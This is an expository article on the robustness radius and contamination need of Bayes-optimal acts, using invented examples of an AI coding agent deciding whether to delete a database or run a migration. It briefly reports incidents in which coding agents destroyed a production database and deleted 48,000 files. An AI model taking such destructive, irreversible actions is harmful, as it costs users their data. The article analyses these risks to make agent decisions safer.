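# How far an AI agent's prior can be wrong before its best action changes: the robustness radius of a Bayes-optimal act

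## What the robustness radius measures and where it comes from

Decision theory's standard advice for choosing under uncertainty is to maximise expected utility, which means giving each way the world might be a probability and taking the option with the highest average value. The robustness radius is the largest error in those probabilities, expressed as a share between 0 and 100 per cent, that leaves the chosen option the best one. Operations researchers and statisticians have studied versions of the question of how wrong the probabilities can be before the best option changes since the 1960s. A newer use is for AI agents, which are software systems that act on a user's behalf by editing files, running commands or spending money.

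Suppose a coding agent has to free disk space and finds a database that looks like a leftover test copy but could be the production database, the live one customers depend on. These two possibilities are the *states*, the ways the world might be that affect the outcome. The agent can choose among three *acts*: delete the database, ask the user and wait, or lock the database so that nobody can delete it. Each act has a *utility* in each state, a number for how good the result would be. The agent's *reference prior*, written π0, is the set of probabilities it actually uses before looking at any further evidence. Here π0 gives 99 per cent to the test copy and 1 per cent to production, and the utilities are invented.

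| Act | Utility if test copy | Utility if production | Expected utility under π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 10 | −190 | 8.0 |
| Ask and wait | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Lock | 1 | 11 | 1.1 |

Deletion has an expected utility of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 190 = 8, two units more than asking. A *Bayes act* under a distribution is an act with the highest expected utility under it, so deletion is the Bayes act under π0.

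Deletion remains the best act until the probability of production rises from 1 to 2 per cent, where its expected utility, 10 − 200 × 0.02 = 6, equals that of asking. Error in the prior is usually measured by *contamination*, which replaces π0 with the mixture (1−ε)π0 + εq, where q is some other distribution over the states and ε is the contaminated share. The worst q for deletion puts all its probability on production. With ε at 1 per cent, the probability of production is then 1.99 per cent, and deletion is still slightly better than asking. The two acts tie when ε is about 1.01 per cent, so the robustness radius of deletion is about 1 per cent.

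More generally, the priors that count as possible corrections of π0 form its *neighbourhood*, which grows with ε. The *robustness radius* is the largest ε for which the chosen act is a Bayes act under every prior in the neighbourhood. Because the act must be optimal under all of these priors, the most damaging q determines the radius. Contamination that favours the test copy does not affect the radius, since any amount of it only strengthens the case for deletion.

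A companion measure, the *contamination need*, applies to the acts that the agent did not choose. It is the smallest ε for which an act is a Bayes act under at least one prior in the neighbourhood. For asking, it is about 1 per cent. For locking, it is about 49 per cent, because locking overtakes asking only when the probability of production reaches one half. Some acts are not best under any prior, so no amount of contamination is enough. Deleting the database along with its backups is one of these if it is worse than plain deletion in both states.

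The radius measures how far the prior can be wrong before the best action changes, not how likely an error of that size is. A radius of 1 per cent therefore doesn't mean that deletion has a 1 per cent chance of being a mistake. An agent with a small radius may be perfectly safe if its prior is excellent, while a large radius may not be enough if the prior is very poor.

### A change of act, a loss of value and a bad act

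The radius measures how far the prior can be wrong before the best act changes. People who ask whether a decision is "robust" often want to know how much they stand to lose if the prior is wrong, which the radius doesn't measure. In the toy case, if the true probability of production is 2.1 per cent, the best act has changed, but an agent that deletes anyway loses only 0.2 units of expected utility. At 3 per cent it loses 2 units, and at 50 per cent it loses 96. The loss is zero at the edge of the radius and grows beyond it at a rate that depends on the stakes. If the choice were between two nearly identical ways of asking the user, the radius could be just as small, or smaller, and the possible loss negligible.

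Felli and Hazen (1998), two researchers in medical decision analysis, made this a general objection in *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information*. They argued that the usual measures capture only whether a decision would change, even though the payoff at stake is often small. These measures can therefore make a problem look much more sensitive than it is. They proposed using the expected value of perfect information instead, which is how much better the decision-maker would do, on average, by learning the uncertain quantity before choosing.

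In *A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis* (1999), Felli and Hazen calculated how much perfect knowledge of each input would be worth in a published analysis of treatments for a throat cancer. The best option, surgery followed by radiation, had an expected value of 108 quality-adjusted weeks of survival. The original analysts had looked for the thresholds at which another treatment would become the best option, and had judged the choice sensitive to five inputs. Felli and Hazen found that perfect knowledge of any one of the five was worth less than 1.2 per cent of the 108 weeks, or under a week and a half. The most valuable input to know was the chance of disease-free survival after radiation, which was not among the five.

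This is a fair criticism of any measure of distance to a threshold, including the robustness radius. But to calculate the value of information, Felli and Hazen had to give each uncertain input a probability distribution, which they pieced together from the ranges and comments in the original paper. A radius doesn't require these distributions. The value of information is more useful when someone can say how likely the errors are. When nobody can, the radius is still available, but the size of the loss has to be calculated separately.

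Statisticians have also developed theory about loss of value. Kadane and Chuang opened *Stable Decision Problems* (technical report 1976, journal article 1978) with a remark by the probabilist Bruno de Finetti that any opinion "(so much more the initial one) is only vaguely acceptable". They called a decision problem strongly stable if small errors in the opinion or in the loss function cannot lead to substantially worse decisions, whether or not the decision itself changes.

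In one of their examples of instability, a statistician must estimate an unknown number, and the loss is the square of the error. If a share 1/n of the prior moves to the single value n, the prior's mean shifts by about 1 even when n is very large, because the value grows as fast as the share shrinks. The best estimate shifts with the mean, so the extra expected loss stays near 1 as n grows. Kadane and Chuang proved that squared error on the whole number line is unstable in this way, whereas losses that have an upper limit and vary continuously with the unknown quantity are stable under any prior. A problem with finitely many states and finite utilities, like the coding agent's, avoids this instability because the extra loss shrinks along with the contamination. The loss can still be large at levels of contamination that matter in practice. More recently, Stanca's *Robust Bayesian Choice*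 (2023) also defined robustness to the prior as a form of continuity in the value of the decision problem.

Neither the radius nor the loss shows whether the act is good. Suppose the coding agent never considers asking or locking and compares only two acts, deleting the database and deleting it together with the backups. Plain deletion is better in both states, so it is the Bayes act under every prior and its radius is 100 per cent, the maximum. The loss from a wrong prior is zero, because no other act on the list would have done better. But plain deletion still destroys the live data if the database turns out to be production. Both measures take the list of acts and the utilities as given, so an act can score perfectly on both and still be disastrous if the list omits the sensible option or the utilities don't match what the user cares about.

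### From probability errors to contaminated priors

The early work came from operations research, the applied mathematics of planning and logistics. In *Sensitivity of Decisions to Probability Estimation Errors*, Isaacs (1963) held that anyone who maximises expected utility must also examine how errors in the probabilities affect the decision. He derived an expression for this sensitivity and suggested a way to choose when the sensitivity is high.

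Five years later Isaacs returned to the subject with Peter Fishburn and Allan Murphy. Fishburn, Murphy and Isaacs (1968) kept the title and added the subtitle *A Reexamination*. They outlined six approaches that might help a decision-maker who has trouble settling on probabilities that feel right. One of these, recognisably the robustness radius, is to find how far the initial estimate must move before another alternative has the highest expected utility. They examined this approach more closely than the rest and gave an iterative algorithm for finding the smallest such movement. The result can reassure a decision-maker who cannot choose between probabilities of 20 and 25 per cent, if the best choice stays the same up to 60 per cent.

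Statisticians studied the same problem. Pierce had already written a dissertation on it at Oklahoma State University, *Method for determining the sensitivity of a Bayes procedure to the prior distribution* (1965), supervised by Leroy Folks. In *Sensitivity of Bayes Procedures to the Prior Distribution* (1969), Pierce and Folks applied the basic approach and algorithm of the 1968 paper to statistical decisions, where the agent sees data before acting. They looked for the nearest prior at which switching acts would save a fixed amount, whereas the 1968 paper had looked for any change of best act. They also did the analysis both before and after the experiment. The data can change the answer, since an error in the prior that would do serious harm before the experiment may do little afterward, or the reverse.

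Contamination entered Bayesian decision-making from robust statistics, and its standard Bayesian treatment dates from the 1980s. In *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, Berger and Berliner (1986) studied the mixture (1−ε)π0 + εq given above, where π0 is an expert's prior and ε is the amount of error one thinks possible in it. They asked how much the posterior probability of a hypothesis could vary with q. Sivaganesan and Berger (1989) did the same for posterior means and variances. In this work the analyst chooses ε and then finds how much the conclusions can vary. To find the robustness radius, the analyst instead fixes the conclusion and solves for ε.

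The older habit is still common, and it makes the word "radius" ambiguous. In *Decision-Theoretic Robustness for Network Models* (2026), for example, the analyst chooses how far the true distribution may lie from the working one, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, and then looks for decisions that still perform well within that distance. Choosing a large radius in this sense means being cautious, while a large robustness radius means that the best action stays the same even if the prior is quite wrong.

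By the 1990s, the search for the smallest change that would alter the best action had expanded from priors to include utilities. The 1997 article *Sensitivity analysis in statistical decision theory* set out a three-step procedure: discard the alternatives that are definitely bad, identify those that might tie for first place with the current choice, and then find the smallest change in the prior or the utilities that would alter the ranking.

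Jansen and Schollmeyer defined the robustness radius and the contamination need in their present form in *Robust Bayes Acts under Prior Perturbations* (May 2026). The paper covers problems with finitely many states and acts, and shows how to compute both measures with linear programming. The radius alone more or less answers the question from 1968, using the unit from 1986. The contamination need adds information about the rival acts by showing which would become best after a small change to the prior and which would need a very different prior. Jansen and Schollmeyer computed both measures for six investment strategies, using past returns on exchange-traded funds, with the states representing different economic regimes.

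### Why the question arises for AI agents

In 1968, the algorithm was useful because the decision-maker had written the probabilities down, looked at them one by one, and doubted them. An AI agent that edits files or runs commands also acts on beliefs about the state of the world, but usually nobody has reviewed those beliefs state by state before it acts.

The toy case resembles a real incident. In *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* ("'The database is destroyed. I am to blame': how an AI reported its mistake"), Antipov (2026) described a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 that mistook a production database for a test one. Backups restored only part of the data. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes a similar accident. A junction is a folder entry that leads to another folder elsewhere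 on the disk, so a deletion can reach files well outside the folder where it seems to happen.

Neither case shows that the agent weighed probabilities and utilities and got a close decision wrong. The agent may have been quite sure, or may never have considered the other state. In the toy case, even complete certainty would leave the radius small. An agent that is 99 per cent sure it is looking at a test copy has a radius of about 1 per cent. If it were completely sure, the radius would still be only 2 per cent, because asking becomes the better act once the probability of production reaches 2 per cent. That threshold is low because deletion brings a modest gain if it is harmless and a very large loss if it is not. Acts that cannot be undone tend to have similar stakes, so the agent's belief has to be very nearly right, however firmly the agent holds it.

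A person who has listed their probabilities and payoffs in a spreadsheet can then calculate the radius with arithmetic. A language model has no such list, so researchers have to infer its degree of belief from its answers to many differently worded prompts, as Smolin and Wilder (2026) did in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*.

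## Writing down the decision and choosing which wrong priors to allow

With two states, as in the toy case, a prior can be wrong only by giving the dangerous state too little or too much probability. A prior over three or more states can be wrong in many more ways, and the radius depends on which of them the analyst allows.

### The migration example

A database migration is a script that changes how a database stores its data, for instance by splitting one table into two. Suppose a coding agent has written one and can choose among three acts: run it now (R), test it on a copy first (T), or ask a human and wait (H). The script may be correct, it may have a fault whose damage someone can undo, or it may have a fault that would damage a production database with no backup. These states must not overlap and must cover every case the agent considers, so that their probabilities add up to 1. The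 numbers are again invented.

| | Script correct | Recoverable fault | Production database, no backup | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference prior π0 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | |
| R: run now | 100 | 20 | −500 | 81.6 |
| T: test on a copy | 80 | 75 | 60 | 79.2 |
| H: ask a human | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70.0 |

R is the Bayes act. Its *advantage*, meaning its expected utility minus a rival's under π0, is 2.4 over T and 11.6 over H, so T is the closer rival. Running the script now yields 20 more utility than testing it if the script is correct, but 55 less if there is a recoverable fault and 560 less if there is no backup.

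Only these gaps matter for the choice between R and T. Adding 1,000 to every act's utility in one state, or doubling every utility, would not change how the acts rank under any prior. Whoever fills in the table therefore needs to estimate only how much worse one act is than another in each state, not what a finished migration is worth in absolute terms.

### Contamination by any distribution

The widest contamination neighbourhood lets q be any distribution over the listed states. Each state keeps at least 1−ε of its reference probability, and the remaining probability ε can be divided among the states in any way. With ε at 5 per cent, the probability that there is no backup can range from 1.9 to 6.9 per cent.

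In *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026) show that the highest expected loss in the neighbourhood is 1−ε times the expected loss under the reference distribution, plus ε times the largest loss in any state. With ε at 5 per cent, the corresponding sum for R's advantage over T is 0.95 × 2.4 − 0.05 × 560 = −25.7, so R does much worse than T in the worst case. The formula has to be applied to the difference between the two acts, not to each act separately, because the prior that is worst for R may not be worst for T, and only one prior can be correct.

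Chen and colleagues also mention that ε can stand for the probability that a source of information is unreliable, an interpretation that suits software agents. Suppose the agent's prior rests on a configuration file that describes the database as a disposable copy. With probability 1−ε the file is up to date and π0 is right. Otherwise the file is uninformative, and any distribution over the states might be right.

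The usual objection is that this neighbourhood is too large. At 5 per cent it includes a prior that more than triples the probability of the worst outcome, even if no one has a reason to believe that prior. Watson and Holmes (2015) remark in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* that statisticians usually restrict q for this reason.

### Restricted contamination

Berger and Berliner studied three classes of contamination: any q, any q that is symmetric and *unimodal* (has a single peak), and any q that leaves the contaminated prior unimodal. Requiring a single peak makes sense for a quantity on a scale, such as hours of downtime, where few people would hold a prior with an isolated spike at exactly 37 hours. Sivaganesan and Berger (1989), in *Ranges of Posterior Measures for Priors with Unimodal Contaminations*, worked out how far conclusions can move when q is unimodal, with and without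 symmetry.

The effect can be large. *Range of the Posterior Probability of an Interval* (Sivaganesan, 1993) considers a child who scores 115 on an intelligence test. The prior for the child's true score is centred on 100 with a standard deviation of 15, and the test's error has a standard deviation of 10. Sivaganesan allowed 10 per cent contamination but required the prior to keep its single peak and its median at 100. The probability that the true score is above 100 then stays between 0.89 and 0.91. If q can be anything, the range widens to about 0.82 to 0.92, according to Peter Huber's 1973 formula, restated in *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures* (Al-Labadi and Evans, 2015).

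Unimodality does not apply to the migration, because its states have no natural order. Restrictions on groups of states are more useful there. Moreno, Martinez and Cano (1996), in *Local Robustness and Influence for Contamination Classes of Prior Distributions*, fixed the probabilities of chosen groups and let q vary only within each group. If a company's logs show that 90 per cent of past scripts were correct but don't record which databases had backups, the analyst could fix the probability of a correct script at 90 per cent and treat only the division of the other 10 per cent as uncertain. At 5 per cent contamination, the probability that there is no backup then rises to at most 2.4 per cent, and R remains 0.4 ahead of T.

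*Partially Identified Ambiguity* (Lim, 2026) discusses prior sets of the same shape in economics, where possibilities are grouped together when data cannot distinguish them. In Lim's example, a policy's effect in a study population is either −2 or 2, and its effect in the population that matters lies within 1 of that figure. The prior gives each group of effects a probability of one half. It can spread that probability in any way within the group, since no amount of data from the study would distinguish those effects.

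Al-Labadi and Evans instead contaminated the prior on the quantity of interest and held everything conditional on that quantity fixed. For the migration, this could mean doubting the 90 per cent while trusting that recoverable faults are four times as common as unrecoverable ones. R then falls 5.5 behind T at 5 per cent contamination. So the two restrictions give opposite answers about the same decision, and which one to use depends on what the agent has good evidence for. If the logs came from another team's scripts, fixing the 90 per cent would rule out the error the agent should worry about.

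Moreno and colleagues also argued that people are usually less sure of the tails of a prior than of its middle, and let ε differ between groups. They suggested values from 0.1 in the middle to 0.4 in the tails. In one of their examples, the possible range of a posterior probability was 0.21 wide with ε at 0.2 everywhere. It shrank to 0.13 when they set ε to zero in the middle and 0.5 in the tails, because most of the range had come from the middle. ε can differ between groups only if the group probabilities are fixed. If q can be any distribution, ε has to be the same for every state, since otherwise the mixture might not add up to 1.

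### Total variation and trimming

The *total variation distance* between two priors is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event, where an event is any set of states. A total variation neighbourhood of 5 per cent contains every prior that gives each event a probability within five percentage points of its probability under the reference prior. This is easy to explain to someone who has to supply the percentage.

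Chen and colleagues show how the total variation neighbourhood relates to contamination. Contamination adds probability to the states where the act does badly. *Trimming* removes up to a fraction ε of the probability from the states where the act does well, then rescales the rest. A total variation neighbourhood contains every prior that either operation can produce at the same ε, and its worst case combines the two.

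In the migration example, trimming reduces R's lead much less than contamination does. Removing five points from "script correct" and rescaling raises the probability that there is no backup from 2 to only 2.1 per cent, and R still leads by 1.5. Trimming can never multiply a state's probability by more than 1/(1−ε), so it suits an agent that may have been somewhat overconfident but has not overlooked anything. Total variation gives nearly the same result as contamination in this example, leaving R behind by 26.6, because both can move about five points onto the worst state.

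The difference is much larger when the chosen act is the cautious one. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 3 per cent to there being no backup and 89 per cent to the script being correct. T is now the Bayes act, 3.4 ahead of R, mainly because of that 3 per cent. If the agent has overestimated the danger, R may actually be better. Contamination can hardly represent this error, since every state keeps at least 1−ε of its probability. Halving a rare state's probability takes 50 per cent contamination. R catches up with T at about 14.5 per cent contamination, but at a total variation distance of only about 0.6 per cent. A large contamination radius for a cautious act may therefore hide how much the choice depends on one small and doubtful probability.

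### Kullback–Leibler divergence

The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* (KL) of a prior π from the reference prior π0 is the sum over states s of π(s) log(π(s)/π0(s)), usually with natural logarithms. It is zero when the two priors are equal and grows as π moves away from π0. A KL neighbourhood of size C contains every prior whose divergence from π0 is at most C.

KL depends on the ratio by which a state's probability changes, unlike contamination and total variation. Raising a state's probability from 50 to 55 per cent requires a divergence of at least 0.005. The minimum for the same five-point increase is 0.039 if the state starts at 2 per cent, about 0.26 if it starts at 0.01 per cent, and infinite if it starts at zero.

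Watson and Holmes recommended KL neighbourhoods for checking decisions made with approximate models. To find the least favourable distribution, one multiplies each state's reference probability by the exponential of a constant times the loss in that state, then rescales. To compare two acts, one replaces the loss with the difference between their losses. Because this only reweights the existing states, it also works when the agent's beliefs consist of a few thousand simulated cases. Watson and Holmes also proved that, within a broad family of divergences, only KL gives the same worst case whether the data arrive all at once or in batches.

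C is hard to choose. Watson and Holmes considered this an open problem but offered some rules of thumb, such as checking how unequal the weights on the simulated cases have become. In an analysis of breast cancer screening schedules, they matched reassignments of 2, 5 and 10 per cent of the probability to divergences of roughly 0.008, 0.08 and 0.3. These figures apply only to that problem. Someone who can say "I might be wrong about one time in twenty" has at least a starting point for ε, but no similar starting point for C.

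The table shows the prior in each neighbourhood that is worst for R against T.

| Neighbourhood | Correct, recoverable fault, no backup (%) | R's expected utility minus T's |
|---|---|---|
| Reference prior only | 90, 8, 2 | 2.4 |
| Contamination by any q, 5% | 85.5, 7.6, 6.9 | −25.7 |
| Contamination with "correct" fixed at 90%, 5% | 90, 7.6, 2.4 | 0.4 |
| Contamination with the ratio of the two faults fixed, 5% | 85.5, 11.6, 2.9 | −5.5 |
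| Trimming, 5% | 89.5, 8.4, 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Total variation, 5% | 85, 8, 7 | −26.6 |
| KL divergence, 0.05 | 83.4, 8.9, 7.7 | −31.4 |

The 0.05 in the last row is a KL divergence, not a share of probability, so the table does not show that KL is the most severe of the measures. With a smaller C, R would have stayed ahead.

All of these neighbourhoods are used to find the worst prior, which may be quite unlike a typical error. Watson and Holmes showed this with a fictitious decision about whether to fund a vaccine. Keeping the status quo had a slightly lower expected loss, but it stopped being the best option at a very small KL radius. When they instead reweighted the simulated cases at random, rather than in the most damaging way, the status quo was still more likely than funding the vaccine to be the best option, even when the random changes were large.

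### States with a prior of zero

An agent may have ruled out a state. Suppose it is certain that a backup exists, and gives a probability of 92 per cent to a correct script and 8 per cent to a recoverable fault. R is then 14 ahead of T. If the list of states still includes a missing backup, 5 per cent contamination can give that state a probability of 5 per cent, which puts R 14.7 behind T.

A KL neighbourhood of any size can't do this. Plummer (2026), in *Decision-Sufficient Posterior Approximation*, defines a "decision robustness radius" in KL terms and notes that every distribution at a finite divergence from the reference gives zero probability wherever the reference does. The calculation still produces an ordinary-looking radius for R, but that radius depends only on the probability of a recoverable fault, not on the possibility of losing the database. The probability of a recoverable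 fault would have to rise from 8 to about 27 per cent before T became better. Trimming has the same limitation.

The limitation comes from the direction in which Plummer, and Watson and Holmes, measure the divergence. If π0 and π are swapped in the formula, priors that put probability on a ruled-out state can have a finite divergence. Watson and Holmes preferred the usual direction partly because it gives a smaller neighbourhood for the same C, but that is not an advantage for an agent that may have dismissed a danger too quickly.

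### Split, merged and missing states

The worst case also depends on how finely the list divides the possibilities. The −500 for running the script without a backup might be an average of two cases: three times out of four the lost data are unimportant and the utility is 0, and otherwise they are customer records and it is −2,000. Listing these as separate states, with probabilities of 1.5 and 0.5 per cent, leaves R's expected utility at 81.6. But the contamination can now put all its probability on the state where customer records are lost, and at 5 per cent contamination R is about 101 behind T instead of 26.

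Splitting a state into new states with the same utilities makes no difference to contamination when q can be any distribution, but it can matter when q is restricted. For example, if q has to be uniform over the listed states, splitting the no-backup state in two raises its share of q from a third to a half.

There is no natural place to stop splitting, since one can usually imagine a slightly worse version of any bad outcome. Where losses have no upper limit, the worst case under contamination is infinite. To deal with this, Chen and colleagues use data to find a bounded region that holds most of the probability, confine the contamination to that region, and limit the rest of the loss separately. A list of states written by hand has a similar effect, because contamination can put probability on the worst state listed but not on anything worse.

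That makes omitted states a more serious problem than states with a prior of zero. In the migration table, T never does worse than 60, so testing looks safe under every prior. But suppose the "copy" shares storage with the live database, so a faulty test run would destroy real data. If this state has a utility of −500 for both R and T and 70 for H, 5 per cent contamination lowers T to about 50, and asking a human is best. Without the extra state, no neighbourhood of any kind or size would have revealed the problem.

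An analyst can add a catch-all state for "something not on this list" and assign a low utility in that state to every act that changes anything. The state's prior can be zero under contamination or total variation but must be positive under KL. Adding the state is better than ignoring unlisted possibilities, but its utilities are guesses, and the radius may depend mostly on them.

### Errors outside the prior

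Whichever neighbourhood the analyst picks, the calculation takes the utilities as given. If losing the database has a utility of −620 instead of −500, R and T tie under the reference prior, with no contamination. Probably no one could estimate that loss to within 24 per cent. The only remedy is to repeat the calculation with other plausible values.

Errors in the *likelihoods*, the probabilities of the evidence in each state, are also left out. Suppose the agent does a dry run, which checks the script without changing any data, and the script passes. All correct scripts pass, and the agent believes that one faulty script in ten also passes, so it lowers its probability of a fault from 10 to 1.1 per cent. If half of all faulty scripts actually pass, the right figure is 5.3 per cent, and the agent underestimates the probability of a fault by a factor of almost five even if its prior was correct.

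Pericchi (1998), in *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness*, considered imprecision in the likelihood typically more important than imprecision in the prior, but thought that statisticians could deal with it better by comparing and testing models. An agent that has to act within a few seconds may not have time to do that. Berger's *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* covers robust methods for uncertain likelihoods as well as for uncertain priors. Watson and Holmes instead placed their neighbourhood around the agent's beliefs after seeing the data. This covers the combined effect of errors in the prior and the likelihoods, but doesn't show which of the two is wrong.

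### Choosing a neighbourhood and recording the choice

Pericchi repeats Berger's four requirements for a class of priors: it should be easy to specify and interpret, easy to compute with, large enough to reflect the real uncertainty, and usable in problems with many dimensions. *A Unifying Frame for Neighbourhood and Distortion Models* (Miranda, Montes and Destercke, 2019) compares classes on more technical grounds. One such ground is the number of corners, the extreme distributions among which a worst case can always be found. With ten states, contamination by any q has at most 10 corners and total variation has up to 6,300, by the formulas in *Vertical Barrier Models as Unified Distortions* (Miranda, Pelessoni and Vicig, 2023). The difference matters little for comparing two acts, because the worst prior under total variation moves probability from the states where the chosen act does best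 to the one where it does worst.

For an agent about to do something it can't undo, contamination by any q is a reasonable default. It needs only one number, and it can put probability on dangers that the agent has dismissed. Total variation is better for checking a cautious act. KL is better when the reference prior comes from a simulation or a well-tested statistical model, because its small probabilities are then based on evidence. If there are good records for some groups of states, a restricted class uses them.

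The analyst should make these choices before calculating anything, because almost any verdict on R has a neighbourhood in the table that supports it. *Evidence, Calibration, and Stability* (Hait, 2026) makes the same demand of hypothesis tests. Hait measures a test result's stability by the smallest change in assumptions that would reverse it, and treats the permitted changes and the scale for measuring them as part of the scientific specification. There is no universal threshold for such a number, so readers need the specification to interpret it.

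A usable record for the migration would contain:

- the three acts and three states, and whether there is a catch-all state
- the utilities, who set them, and which of them are averages over very different outcomes
- the reference prior, and the evidence it already includes, so that the agent doesn't count the dry run twice
- the neighbourhood, any restriction on q, and the reason for that restriction
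- the *regret tolerance* c, which is the loss in expected utility that the user accepts before a change of best act counts as mattering

When c is zero, any change in the best act counts, however small the new act's advantage. Plummer's radius includes a similar tolerance. In the migration, with a tolerance of 1, R would still count as good enough under a prior that makes T better by half a unit.

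## Computing the radius and the contamination need

For contamination by any distribution q, computing the robustness radius takes one division for each rival act. Computing the contamination need requires solving a small linear program, and some other neighbourhoods require a search.

### The radius, one rival at a time

In the migration example, running the script now (R) has an advantage of Δ = 2.4 over its closest rival, testing on a copy (T). R's utility minus T's ranges from 20 if the script is correct to −560 if there is no backup. The *worst shortfall*, M, is the most by which the rival beats R in any single state, which is 560 here.

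The worst q puts all its probability on the state with this shortfall, which makes the expected gap (1−ε)Δ − εM. R is therefore at least as good as T under every prior in the neighbourhood when

(1−ε)Δ − εM ≥ 0, or equivalently ε ≤ Δ/(Δ+M).

Comparing R with T gives 2.4/562.4, or 0.43 per cent. For R against asking a human (H), Δ is 11.6 and M is 570, which gives 2.0 per cent. R must be at least as good as both T and H, so its radius is the smaller figure, 0.43 per cent. At that radius, the probability that there is no backup has risen from 2.00 to only 2.42 per cent.

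In terms of odds, the condition is ε/(1−ε) ≤ Δ/M. If the contamination represents an unreliable configuration file, R remains the best act as long as the odds that the file is unreliable are at most 2.4 to 560, or about 1 to 233. The radius depends only on the ratio of Δ to M, so the rival with the smallest Δ does not always set it. A rival that is 5 units behind R on average but 2,000 ahead in some state would give a radius of 0.25 per cent, smaller than T's. A rival that is never better than the chosen act sets no limit, and if every rival is like that, the radius is 100 per cent.

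The formula also limits R's radius. Δ is an average of the gaps, so it can't exceed the largest gap, 20. Even an agent certain that the script was correct would have a radius of only 20/580, or 3.4 per cent.

Changing a utility usually changes both Δ and M. If running the script without a backup had a utility of −250 instead of −500, Δ would rise to 7.4, M would fall to 310, and the radius would be 2.3 per cent, more than five times its value at −500. At −600 the radius would be only 0.06 per cent.

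With a regret tolerance c, the chosen act may fall behind a rival by up to c. The condition becomes (1−ε)Δ − εM ≥ −c, and the radius against that rival becomes (Δ+c)/(Δ+M), as long as c is less than M. Pierce and Folks required a fixed saving before they counted a change of decision, and that saving plays the same role as c. A tolerance of 1 raises R's radius to 0.60 per cent, and a tolerance of 10 raises it to 2.2 per cent.

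### The contamination need as a linear program

An act is *E-admissible* for a set of priors if it is a Bayes act under at least one of them. The contamination need of an act is therefore the size of the smallest neighbourhood for which it is E-admissible.

To be the best act, H has to be at least as good as both R and T under the same prior, so comparing the rivals one at a time no longer works. H becomes as good as R at 2.0 per cent contamination, but at that level T is better than both.

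*Decision Making under Weakly Structured Information*, a set of summer-school slides (Jansen and Rodemann, 2026), includes an exercise in which the separate comparisons are badly misleading. It has two states and three acts. The first act has a utility of 10 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, the second has the reverse, and the third has 4 in both. If the prior gives the states equal probability, 20 per cent contamination is enough for the third act to do at least as well as either of the others, taken separately. But it does at least as well as the first only if the probability of state 1 is at most 40 per cent, and as the second only if that probability is at least 60 per cent. No prior satisfies both conditions, so no amount of contamination makes the third act best.

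To find the contamination need of an act a, one looks for the smallest ε, together with some q, for which a is at least as good as every rival. This is not yet a linear program, because ε and q are both unknown and the conditions multiply them together. Dividing each condition by 1−ε and writing v = εq/(1−ε) removes the product. The probabilities in q add up to 1, so the entries of v add up to t = ε/(1−ε). The program is then:

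- minimise t, the sum of v(s) over all states s
- with v(s) ≥ 0 in every state
- and, for every rival b, the sum over states of (π0(s) + v(s)) × (utility of a in s − utility of b in s) at least 0.

The contamination need is t/(1+t). The values π0(s) + v(s) add up to more than 1, but rescaling them to sum to 1 does not change which act is best. Decadt, Erreygers and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices*, use rescaled probabilities in the same way to check whether an act is E-admissible.

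T starts 2.4 behind R and gains 560 on it for each unit of v on the no-backup state. It therefore draws level at 2.4/560 = 0.0043 units, so its contamination need is 0.43 per cent. T is still about 9 ahead of H at that point, so the condition on H does not affect this figure.

H starts 9.2 behind T and does better than T only when there is no backup, where it gains just 10. It therefore needs 0.92 units of v, which makes its contamination need 0.92/1.92, or 47.9 per cent. The prior that makes H best puts the probability of no backup at 49 per cent. An agent that compared H only with R would have put the contamination need at 2.0 per cent.

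T's contamination need equals R's radius because, when the Bayes act under π0 is unique, its radius is always the smallest contamination need among its rivals. Below the radius, the act is strictly better than every rival under every prior in the neighbourhood. At the radius, some rival ties with it under one of these priors and so becomes a Bayes act too. Computing both numbers is therefore an easy way to check the arithmetic.

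If the program has no solution, the act is not best under any prior. Decadt and colleagues pair their search for a prior with a second linear problem, which has a solution exactly when the first has none. For a plain list of acts, the second problem is to find a random mixture of the rivals that does better than the act in every state. In the exercise from the slides, choosing between the first two acts by a coin toss gives an expected utility of 5 in both states, while the third act gives 4. In *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*, Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018) wrote that when every prior is allowed, an act is E-admissible unless another act beats it in every state. The third act is a counterexample, unless random mixtures count as acts.

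### Restricted contamination and total variation

If the analyst restricts q, the radius formula still works, but M becomes the largest *expected* shortfall under any permitted q. Suppose the contamination represents an out-of-date configuration file and, in past records, at most one in ten databases with such a file had no backup. Then q can put at most 10 per cent of its probability on the no-backup state. The worst permitted q puts the other 90 per cent on a recoverable fault, so M is 0.1 × 560 + 0.9 × 55 = 105.5, and the radius is 2.4/107.9, or 2.2 per cent.

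The linear program needs only one more condition, that the no-backup entry of v is at most a tenth of t. T's contamination need then rises to 2.2 per cent as well. H can no longer become the best act, because even the most favourable q leaves it 3.5 behind T.

Total variation and trimming also have short formulas here. Let G be the largest gap in R's favour, the 20 units it gains over T if the script is correct. Under total variation, each unit of probability moved from this best state to the no-backup state lowers the expected gap by G+M, so the radius is Δ/(G+M) = 2.4/580, or 0.41 per cent. Trimming only removes probability from the best state, so the radius is Δ/G, or 12 per cent. Both formulas hold only until the best state has no probability left. After that, probability has to come from the next-best state, which lowers the expected gap by less per unit.

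The table gives R's radius for each neighbourhood, including the Kullback–Leibler one described below, and the prior at which T catches up.

| Neighbourhood | Radius of R | Correct, recoverable fault, no backup (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination by any q | 0.43% | 89.6, 8.0, 2.42 |
| Contamination with at most 10% of q on no backup | 2.2% | 88.0, 9.8, 2.18 |
| Contamination with "correct" fixed at 90% | 5.9% | 90.0, 7.5, 2.48 |
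| Contamination with the ratio of the two faults fixed | 1.5% | 88.6, 9.1, 2.27 |
| Total variation | 0.41% | 89.6, 8.0, 2.41 |
| Trimming | 12% | 88.6, 9.1, 2.27 |
| KL divergence | 0.0004 nats | 89.5, 8.1, 2.39 |

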